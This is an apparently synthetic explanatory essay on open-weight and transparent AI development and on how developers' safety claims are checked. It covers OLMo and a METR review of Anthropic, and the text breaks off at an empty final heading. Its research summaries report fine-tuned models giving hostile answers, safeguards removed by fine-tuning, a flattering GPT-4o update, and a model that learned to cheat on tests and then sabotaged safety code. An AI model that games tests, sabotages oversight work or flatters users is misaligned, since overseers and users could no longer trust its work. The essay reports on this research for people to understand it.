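# Open-weight and transparent AI development, and how developers check each other's safety work

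## What developers release and the arguments about it

A modern AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which software runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run or alter the model without paying for the training again. Some developers, such as Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China, have put such files on the internet for anyone to download. Others, such as Anthropic, keep them and sell access to the model as a service.

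Outsiders can examine a published model, but they can also misuse it, and people who care about AI safety disagree about which effect matters more. When a developer publishes little, its rivals and everyone else have to trust its statements about safety unless somebody finds a way to check them.

### What there is to release

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components that a developer could publish. With the weights and the short program that runs them, a person can use the model, measure its behaviour and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. It can add skills, such as a language that the developer neglected, or weaken the model's safeguards, which are its protections against harmful use. A developer can train safeguards into the model so that it refuses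 certain requests, or whoever hosts the model can add them as separate filters on what users type and what the model returns.

A researcher who has the training data, the material the model learned from, can search it for the source of an odd or harmful output, which is very hard to find from the weights alone. Training code and its settings show how the developer processed the data and ran the training, and let others repeat the procedure or change one step of it. Some developers also keep copies of the weights from earlier points in training, which show how the model changed. Documentation is easier to share than any of this. A model card describes intended uses, test results and known risks, a data card summarises the dataset, and a technical report explains the model at more length, though often not in enough detail to rebuild it.

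White and colleagues sort releases into three classes by what the recipient can do. With the final weights and documentation, people can study, modify and pass on the model, but they can't confirm everything the developer claims about it. If they also have the training and testing code, they can test many of those claims. To follow the whole process, they also need the datasets and intermediate versions of the model, and to repeat it they need enough computing power.

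People disagree about how much of this a developer must share for a release to count as "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a definition for AI that requires the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* justifies leaving out the data on the grounds that practitioners do not necessarily use the original data when they modify a trained model. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes that choice as contested and reserves "fully open source" for releases that include the data. Much of the disagreement is about what the recipient wants to do with the model. Someone adapting a finished model can usually manage without the training data, but someone investigating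 why the model behaves as it does, or whether the developer has described its training truthfully, can learn little without it.

### From closed to fully open

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, arranges the options for releasing a model in seven steps. At one end, a company lets nobody outside use the model, as Google did with Flamingo. It can instead offer the model through a single application (Midjourney v7), accept requests from customers' own software (Anthropic's Claude 4), or let customers fine-tune the model through its service (OpenAI's GPT-5). In all four cases the model is closed, meaning that outsiders can use it, if at all, only through the developer or a partner, and the weights are not released.

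The next step is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, usually without the training data or training code. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Some developers go further and release the weights, data and code under a licence that restricts their use, as the BigScience research collaboration did with BLOOM. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate versions, without such restrictions.

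Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that this overstates how much the developer has disclosed. They also doubt that licence terms offer much protection, citing the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Once someone has downloaded the files, the developer has no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

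### What changes once the weights are out

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them, though it can publish a closed model's weights later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI released that August, the company could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but the copies already downloaded would have kept working. Sites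 that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think puts off many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still use it.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model in any way. They can easily switch off filters that run around the model, and fine-tuning can undo the refusals inside it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and they report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also erode safeguards by accident. Users trick closed models too, with cleverly worded prompts, and some researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell, but closed developers can notice and respond.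 Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes hardware and expertise that most people lack, and Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of these models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors.

Finally, a developer that publishes weights cannot see how they are used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do and a publisher of weights cannot: monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, revoke a user's access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. Hosts have only a narrow view of what their customers build, as Tse and colleagues concede, but a host can still cut off an account.

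Keeping a model closed depends on the developer's security. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gains the same freedom as someone who downloads open ones, probably over a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that current data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### The arguments

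Supporters of openness make four main arguments, and two of them concern safety directly.

When anyone can download a model, more people can look for flaws in it and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims without asking permission. Bengio and colleagues accept that this makes flaws more likely to be found, but add that discovery isn't guaranteed.

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, especially the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. DeepSeek's release of R1 gave independent researchers a model near the frontier to work on. Closed developers also benefit, because they frequently adopt techniques that others first developed on open-weight models, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

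One argument for open weights is that they spread power. If a few companies hold all the capable models, everyone else depends on them. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and most states rely on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit. With open weights, a country without large data centres can download a model, inspect it and adapt it, but it still cannot train the next one.

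*Local control.* A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines, store its data there, and adapt the model to a language or task that no large company finds profitable. It can also keep using the model even if the developer changes its prices or goes out of business.

The first argument against releasing weights is *misuse*. People who want help with fraud, cyberattacks or weapons can take a capable model and remove its safeguards. How much this matters depends on marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, and on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *Lost oversight* makes misuse worse because nobody can detect it early or trace it afterwards. It also makes AI-generated images and text harder to label, because a user who runs the model privately can remove any marking the developer built in.

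CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out two further objections in an overview written after a US executive order of October 2023. One is that release *speeds up rivals*. Fine-tuning a published model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, so open weights could help China get around US limits on the export of advanced chips. This is the same spread of power discussed earlier, viewed from the side that would lose its lead. When CSET wrote, the community building on open models was mainly in the United States and allied countries, but the overview already named China's DeepSeek among the foreign developers releasing capable ones. Chinese developers have since become particularly important suppliers, according to Bengio and colleagues.

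The remaining objection is that developers may not recover their costs. Customers who can download a model for free may not pay for access to a closed one, and developers may then invest less in training. Keeping a model closed does not completely prevent imitation, since a competitor can train its own model on the closed model's outputs. This technique is known as distillation, and some developers' licences forbid it.

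CSET points out that some safety advocates favour releasing weights because of the scrutiny it brings, while others oppose it because of the misuse it allows. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. They think no developer should release weights without first assessing the risks, including what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. They also warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable by itself.

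The framework by Tse and colleagues is a joint work of Beijing-based Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI. It cites the first of these judgments but leaves out the condition about dangerous capability. The omission matters because the framework covers models at or near the frontier, for which that condition is hardest to meet.

### Open weights, open records and public reporting

People in this debate tend to conflate three kinds of openness. Open weights give outsiders the model itself. Open training records, meaning the data, code and intermediate versions, let them see how it was made. Public reporting is whatever a developer chooses to write about its models and practices, and a company can publish a great deal of it without releasing any weights or training records.

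Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that some developers that publish their weights disclose less overall than some that don't. The index scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The five open-weight developers did better on average than the eight closed ones, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26, although both publish weights. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Anthropic, which does not release its weights, came second in 2025, and Meta, which had published the Llama models, came fifth. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Some of that fall may be due to the new and stricter indicators that the index introduced in 2025, rather than to growing secrecy.

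*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens to models after release. Downloading a model's weights does not provide this information. The index measures only whether a company has disclosed something useful, so it cannot establish that the disclosure is true.

### Checking what developers keep private

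A closed developer usually runs its own evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and publishes a summary. The summaries seldom give enough detail to establish under what conditions the company ran a test, whether the result holds in ordinary use, or whether anyone softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more summaries would not solve this, because some details are rightly confidential and many mean little to a reader without expertise. It also notes that other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework", and calls for independent auditors with access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. Several of the authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. The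 proposal would enlarge their own field, which is a reason to read it with some care, although the argument about confidentiality does not depend on who makes it.

Publishing a model's weights would not remove the need for outside checks on the company that built it. Outsiders can test the model, but they cannot learn from it how well the company guards its systems, how it uses unreleased models internally, or who has the authority to stop a launch.

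Rival developers can check each other more directly through a cross-developer evaluation, in which one company runs its own safety tests on another's model. The testers have deep expertise and different habits, but also a commercial interest in the result. Several companies can instead admit the same outside assessors. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. The developer may ask for redaction, the removal of sensitive information from the assessor's report.

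Companies can also share information about threats, incidents and safety methods without opening their models to one another. Competition law restricts some dealings between competitors, so this sharing may need an antitrust safe harbour, a legal rule that protects specified kinds of cooperation. Peer inspection goes further, with staff from other AI companies visiting a developer to examine how it handles safety in practice.

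All of these still allow a developer to mislead its visitors to some degree. Technical verification is meant to make that harder by checking claims against evidence that does not depend on trusting the developer. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge that the top two are not yet feasible.

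## OpenAI's founding plan: spreading AI widely as a check on power

Elon Musk (head of Tesla and SpaceX), Sam Altman (then head of the startup investor Y Combinator) and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. They planned to share its work so that no single company or person could control AI. Google was far ahead in the field at the time and owned DeepMind, the laboratory whose success Musk feared most. By 2019 OpenAI was holding back its best language model, and it has been mainly a closed developer since.

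### The plan of 2015

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In a June email, he proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. Both emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence that emerged from a lawsuit between the two men or that OpenAI published in its own defence. The parties wanted to win the case, so the collection is probably incomplete.

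The version of the public announcement that OpenAI (2015) now displays calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copies in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) read "as is possible safely". Both wordings were in circulation within a week, so the difference is no evidence that OpenAI removed "safely" later. Altman's emails support the more cautious wording. In November he had planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

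Altman was less guarded in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the blogger Scott Alexander quoted days later in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and said it would be open source and usable by everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the few who aren't. He said many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, but nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

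### How the policy changed

The first retreat from openness came in private, about three weeks after the launch. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, which argues that open-sourcing AI is dangerous, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message, and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied within the hour. Sutskever accepted that if AI progress came suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

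The founders still made the balance-of-power argument. In March another co-founder, Greg Brockman, wrote in a draft reply to a magazine's fact-checker that many agents of about the same capability could keep any one bad actor in check. But he also acknowledged in the draft that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology.

The founders then changed their minds about what AI would cost. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that large computing clusters mattered less. If he was right, a small laboratory could lead the field, and everyone else could catch up by reading its publications. According to OpenAI (2024), the founders concluded in early 2017 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people in any subject, would take billions of dollars a year. In January 2018 the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI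 for Tesla, warned Musk that an algorithm is inert without scale. A laboratory that published its research but couldn't afford to compete might be helping Google for free.

Karpathy wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla. Instead, according to its own timeline, OpenAI announced in March 2019 a company within the non-profit that could pay investors a capped return. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, according to DT Next's *OPENAI case*.

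That same year OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in stages. It published a small version in February but withheld the larger ones because it feared misuse, and it released the full weights only in November. GPT-3 followed in 2020 as a paid service, and OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in 2025. In his email, Sutskever had imagined OpenAI becoming less open as it approached human-level AI. It did so with much weaker models, just as it began to need paying customers, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to caution and how much to commercial pressure.

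OpenAI now cites the hundreds of millions of people who use its free service as evidence that it still spreads the benefits of AI. That may be true, but the original plan was for people to have their own AI, which they could use against anyone who abused AI. Users of the free service only have access that OpenAI can withdraw.

Musk eventually sued OpenAI, calling it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft in his complaint (Fortune, 2024). In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission, and Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that no court had done so by August.

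### Testing the argument

Altman's reply to Levy needs three premises:

- Many actors hold comparable AI systems.
- Defenders can match attackers.
- No actor gains a decisive lead.

Alexander mainly attacks the last of these in his essay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines all three in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He uses "openness" mostly to mean the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, since few people in 2015 were thinking about downloadable weights, but most of his reasoning also applies to them.

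Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More groups can then work near the frontier. Openness therefore makes developers' systems more comparable, as the plan assumes, and publishing weights makes them more comparable still.

Open weights still do not make the recipients equals. Suppose a university with 8 chips and a company with 80,000 download the same model. A single copy answers a question equally well for both. But the company can run ten thousand times as many copies, or let each one work far longer on a problem, and it can train a successor while the university waits for somebody else to publish one. This difference hardly matters for drafting letters, but it matters a great deal for searching software for flaws or running thousands of experiments, where the amount of work done determines who gets results first.

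Bostrom concludes from this that sharing the algorithms would tie influence over AI more closely to existing wealth and power, since money buys computing power. He allows for an exception if hardware is plentiful and a single idea is missing, because a small group could then add that idea to the shared work and win. The founders' estimate of billions a year suggests that hardware is not plentiful. If so, openness mostly helps actors that are already large, and it is a weak check on Google in particular.

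**Defence against attack.** Altman assumed that good actors outnumber bad ones and that the larger group would prevail. Bostrom's counterexample is a cheap, engineered microorganism that could wreck the natural environment and would be prohibitively expensive to protect against. The more independent actors can make it, the more likely one of them is to release it, whether through malice, blackmail or accident.

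The risk grows quickly with the number of holders. As an invented example, suppose each holder of such a tool has a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 1% with ten holders and about 63% with a thousand. The good intentions of the other 999 don't reduce the risk unless they can stop the release or repair the damage.

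Bostrom presents this as a possibility and doesn't claim that attack always wins. The premise probably holds for some harms but not others. A company can use a model to find and fix faults in its own software before an attacker does, but nobody can protect a population against a new disease overnight. A general policy of release has to be safe even in the worst of these cases, and Altman's analogy with human society is no reason to think it would be.

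Alexander concedes that the founders' plan makes most sense if AI improves slowly, because many AIs will then be roughly equal in strength and it will matter who controls them. He worries about a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability within weeks. Giving everyone an AI would then be pointless, because events would move too fast for it to help. His main evidence is an analogy with evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. The analogy is suggestive at best, because the time evolution took is a poor guide to the effort engineers will need. AI has so far improved over years rather than weeks, which favours the founders' plan, but the sudden jump Alexander feared could still happen.

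Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer monopolises advanced AI, but he objects that it also shrinks the lead a careful developer could use to make its system safe. If a developer has a working system and needs six more months to build and test the means of controlling it, a long lead lets it take that time. If rivals are close behind, it has to skip the work or let someone less careful take the lead. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Openness also increases the number of competitors, which makes them harder to coordinate.

 

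The forum post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous by giving it a credible competitor to race against, and that OpenAI's published results would help others who might care less about safety to join the race.

### Why a balance of power does not prevent accidents

Even if all three premises held, they would deal only with people who use AI to do harm. Alexander complains that Levy and the founders discussed who would "use" a superhuman AI as though it were a kitchen appliance. He replaces Dr. Evil with Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his designs before the testing is done, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on. Dr. Amoral means no harm, and he doesn't have to be typical, because when designs are open, the most careless developer determines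 how soon the system is switched on.

Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that rival AIs would contain the damage. Openness encourages developers to build on the same code, so their systems may share a flaw and fail together. Systems that work well separately can also interact badly, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". And AIs that keep one another in check might not protect people, just as competition among modern humans did little to protect other hominid species.

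He also makes the best case he can for the founders' plan. Different developers would give their AIs different goals, no AI would be strong enough to take over, and all would compete to offer people good terms, much as companies do. He doubts that this would last without a state powerful enough to enforce the law on the AIs. The plan to disperse power would then depend on a strong central authority.

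### Two replies, and the question of timing

Defenders of the founding plan can argue that concentrated power is also dangerous. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought many people were justifiably afraid of letting a few people control AGI and its values. Alexander gives this fear little weight. He expects governments to break up a company that grows too powerful, and he says that even a world ruled by Google would not be as bad as human extinction. His only reassurance about a government taking the lead is that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons. It is reasonable to rank extinction as worse, but that doesn't determine which policy is better. If a sudden takeoff is unlikely and abuse of concentrated power is likely, the lesser harm may deserve more attention.

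OpenAI's history gives the fear some support. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk that the company structure under negotiation could let him become the dictator of an AGI, which OpenAI existed to prevent. Musk had written that his initial control would change quickly. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports Altman's later testimony that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said he might pass it to his children. Altman was a defendant when he testified, but Sutskever and Brockman had already raised the worry in 2017, before the lawsuit. The founders argued over shares and board seats, and publishing the code would not have settled who controlled the laboratory.

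Another reply is that secrecy hides failures. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by calling for public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. Bostrom offers some support for this concern, arguing that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because poor performance soon becomes obvious while safety problems may not. Outsiders can correct that optimism, and they may care more about safety than people whose careers depend on the product. But Bostrom's conclusion is narrower than Hibbard's. He favours sharing safety techniques and letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a developer's plans, which does not require publishing everything needed to build the system.

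Much of the remaining disagreement is about when the benefits and harms of openness occur. Bostrom thinks almost any increase in openness is desirable in the near term, since it spreads useful technology at little cost. But he thinks publishing science and code probably increases the risk of catastrophe over the long term, mainly by making the AI race more competitive. The answer also depends on whose interests count. Faster progress could save people alive today who would otherwise die before advanced AI arrived, while someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care more about avoiding a catastrophe.

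A laboratory could try to have both by starting open and closing later, as Sutskever proposed. But Bostrom points out that rivals and the public have reason to trust a promise to share advanced AI only if the developer cannot easily withdraw it, and a developer that plans to close when the technology becomes powerful has kept the right to withdraw it.

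## OLMo and open training records: what outsiders can learn

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes nearly everything about its OLMo language models, including the text used to train them. OpenAI, by contrast, published less as its models improved. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first OLMo models, argues that researchers need full access to language models to study them scientifically, including their biases and risks. It credits earlier projects with similar openness, including BLOOM and Pythia, a set of small models built for research. Ai2 released OLMo 3 in late 2025.

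### What Ai2 released

OLMo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the release a complete "model flow", meaning that it includes every stage of training, every checkpoint (a saved version of the model), all the data, and the software needed to build the model.

| Stage | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 6 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and mathematics |
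| Midtraining | About 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code, and questions with answers |
| Long-context training | 50 to 100 billion tokens, including many long documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Requests paired with good answers |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | Pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems for which software can score the model's answer |

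Outsiders can download the model from before the last three training stages and from after each one. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a post-training study unrelated to safety, used these checkpoints for OLMo 3 and several older OLMo models. It records the exact version of each file so anyone can repeat the work on the same models.

Few companies disclose nearly as much as OLMo's developers do. The companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index averaged about 40 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A company can earn points just by describing its training data, which doesn't let outsiders search it.

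### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Suppose OLMo 3 gives a user a false and dangerous answer about mixing cleaning products. Because Ai2 has published the training data, a researcher can search it for the source of that answer, which would be impossible with only the weights.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Ai2 built for this search. The software finds the longest runs of words in the model's answer that also appear verbatim in the training data. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so it uses an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, and looks up phrases as a reader would look up a name in a directory. It then keeps only the most unusual phrases, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by how closely they match the conversation. If a web page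 with the same odd wording about bleach comes up, it may be a source of the model's answer.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match between an answer and a training document does not prove that the document caused the answer, and the search misses any source that the model has paraphrased. *Olmo 3* says that the same kind of search works on the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. According to the paper, no other reasoning model allowed this at the time.

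A tendency to agree with users who are wrong, like many behaviours, is more likely to come from a whole stage of training than from any one document. To find the stage, a researcher can ask each checkpoint the same few hundred questions. In a hypothetical case, the model agrees with the user's mistake 6% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 24% after preference tuning and 25% at the end. The jump suggests that the preference data is responsible. The researcher can then count the pairs in which the answer marked as better is also the one that flatters the user, delete them, and rerun preference tuning from the checkpoint just before the jump, with everything else unchanged. If the rate stays near 6%, the deleted pairs were the cause.

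A developer that releases only its weights usually publishes the finished model and sometimes the pretrained one. By comparing the two, an outsider could learn that the flattery arose after pretraining, but could not find the data responsible or run the experiment that confirms it. A university could afford that experiment if the behaviour arose late in training. Pretraining the larger OLMo 3 model again would cost millions of dollars, so a cause in the earliest data is much harder to confirm even when the data are public.

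### Safety findings that needed open models

The best-known recent case began with a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The researchers used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which does not let customers look inside the model, so they could show the effect but not examine its mechanism.

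In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even a model with half a billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop, showed the effect. A companion paper by the same group, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), compared the activity inside a fine-tuned model when it gave harmful answers with the activity when it gave normal ones. The average difference is a direction in the model's internal space. Removing that direction from models fine-tuned on other kinds of bad advice eliminated most of the harmful behaviour. Different kinds of bad advice therefore seem to cause much the same internal change, which developers might be able to monitor.

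The weights were enough for that work, but not to explain why the model had such a direction, because Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data.

Open data also let researchers change a model's training text from the start and measure the effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights, varying how much text about AI they included. They tested the models on questions with a safe option and a misaligned one. Adding documents about AI systems that misbehave made misaligned choices more common, while adding documents about AI systems that behave well cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it. If this holds for larger models, what people write about dangerous AI slightly affects how dangerous AI is, and developers could counteract that effect cheaply.

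Missing records also slow research on filtering, the removal of hazardous material from data before training. Casper and colleagues report that filtering greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology but had little effect when OpenAI tried a version of it on gpt-oss. They cannot say exactly why the results differ, partly because developers' model cards often omit how much data the filter removed and how much computing power it used.

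However, there is at least one important finding that outsiders could not have made. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025, most of them Anthropic staff) examines what happens when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks, for instance by making a test program report success without solving the problem. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks used in producing Claude. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to help write code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

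The finding matters because Anthropic's staff could show that the problem arises in production tasks that the company actually used. If an outsider had built an artificial set of tasks that rewards cheating, critics could have replied that no company trains its models that way. But because the production tasks are secret, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of them.

### Do results on small models carry over?

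OLMo 3 is not among the most capable models. *Olmo 3* claims that its 32-billion-weight base model beats all other fully open base models, but that group is small. The strongest open-weight models themselves trail the best closed ones, by 6 to 12 months according to the estimates from 2024 and 2025 that Casper and colleagues cite.

Emergent misalignment appears in both small open models and GPT-4o, but the size of the effect differs. The insecure code that made GPT-4o misbehave about 20% of the time had only around a quarter of that effect on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, so anyone who studied only the open model would have underestimated the problem.

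Findings about how a behavior arises probably carry over to larger models better than findings about how often it occurs, though each case needs checking. Results on training data are the least certain to carry over, because a larger model may learn a dangerous subject from fewer examples. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and they think the research most relevant to risk will test realistic changes to training data on frontier models. Only the companies that build those models can currently do this. Small open models are therefore useful for finding problems and developing tests for them, but results from them are poor evidence that a much stronger model is safe.

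### The objection that training details speed up rivals

Ai2 can publish its methods without much worry about advancing the frontier, since the leading companies already have more advanced ones. The same disclosure by a leading company could help competitors catch up. Anthropic made this argument in November 2026, when METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reported on how fast the company was improving its systems.

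METR had unusually deep access, working from internal records and about 15 staff interviews between August and October. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and that METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

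Public releases don't show all of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (computing power) did not explain the speed-up, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

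According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the full report, which ran to about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length, points out that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

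That loss is serious because the forecast depends on the missing information. A company that has doubled its pace may soon run short of chips, data or good ideas, or it may double its pace again. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months, but it said its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Without the missing information, other experts cannot look for anything METR may have overlooked.

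A companion review gives some idea of what outsiders miss when they see only the public version of a document. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public report alone would have had little reason to suspect.

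Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that revealing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

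His argument is strong where it concerns methods. Most research ideas fail. If a company tries twenty changes to its training and only one works, a rival who learns which one can skip the other nineteen. The rival catches up, and the leader has less time for safety work. This is Bostrom's objection to openness, applied to a single company's research records.

The roadmap argument is much weaker for measurements of the result. Rivals can use a graph of how quickly a company's models are improving to see where they stand, and it may spur them on, but they can't learn from it what to do. McCandlish's statement does not separate the two kinds of information, and the public cannot judge how much of each Anthropic removed. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, so the redactions served its business whether or not they served safety. The argument also counts only against publication,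 since Anthropic could show the full report to a government, or to a second group of assessors bound to secrecy, without helping any competitor.

### OpenAI publishes its own figures

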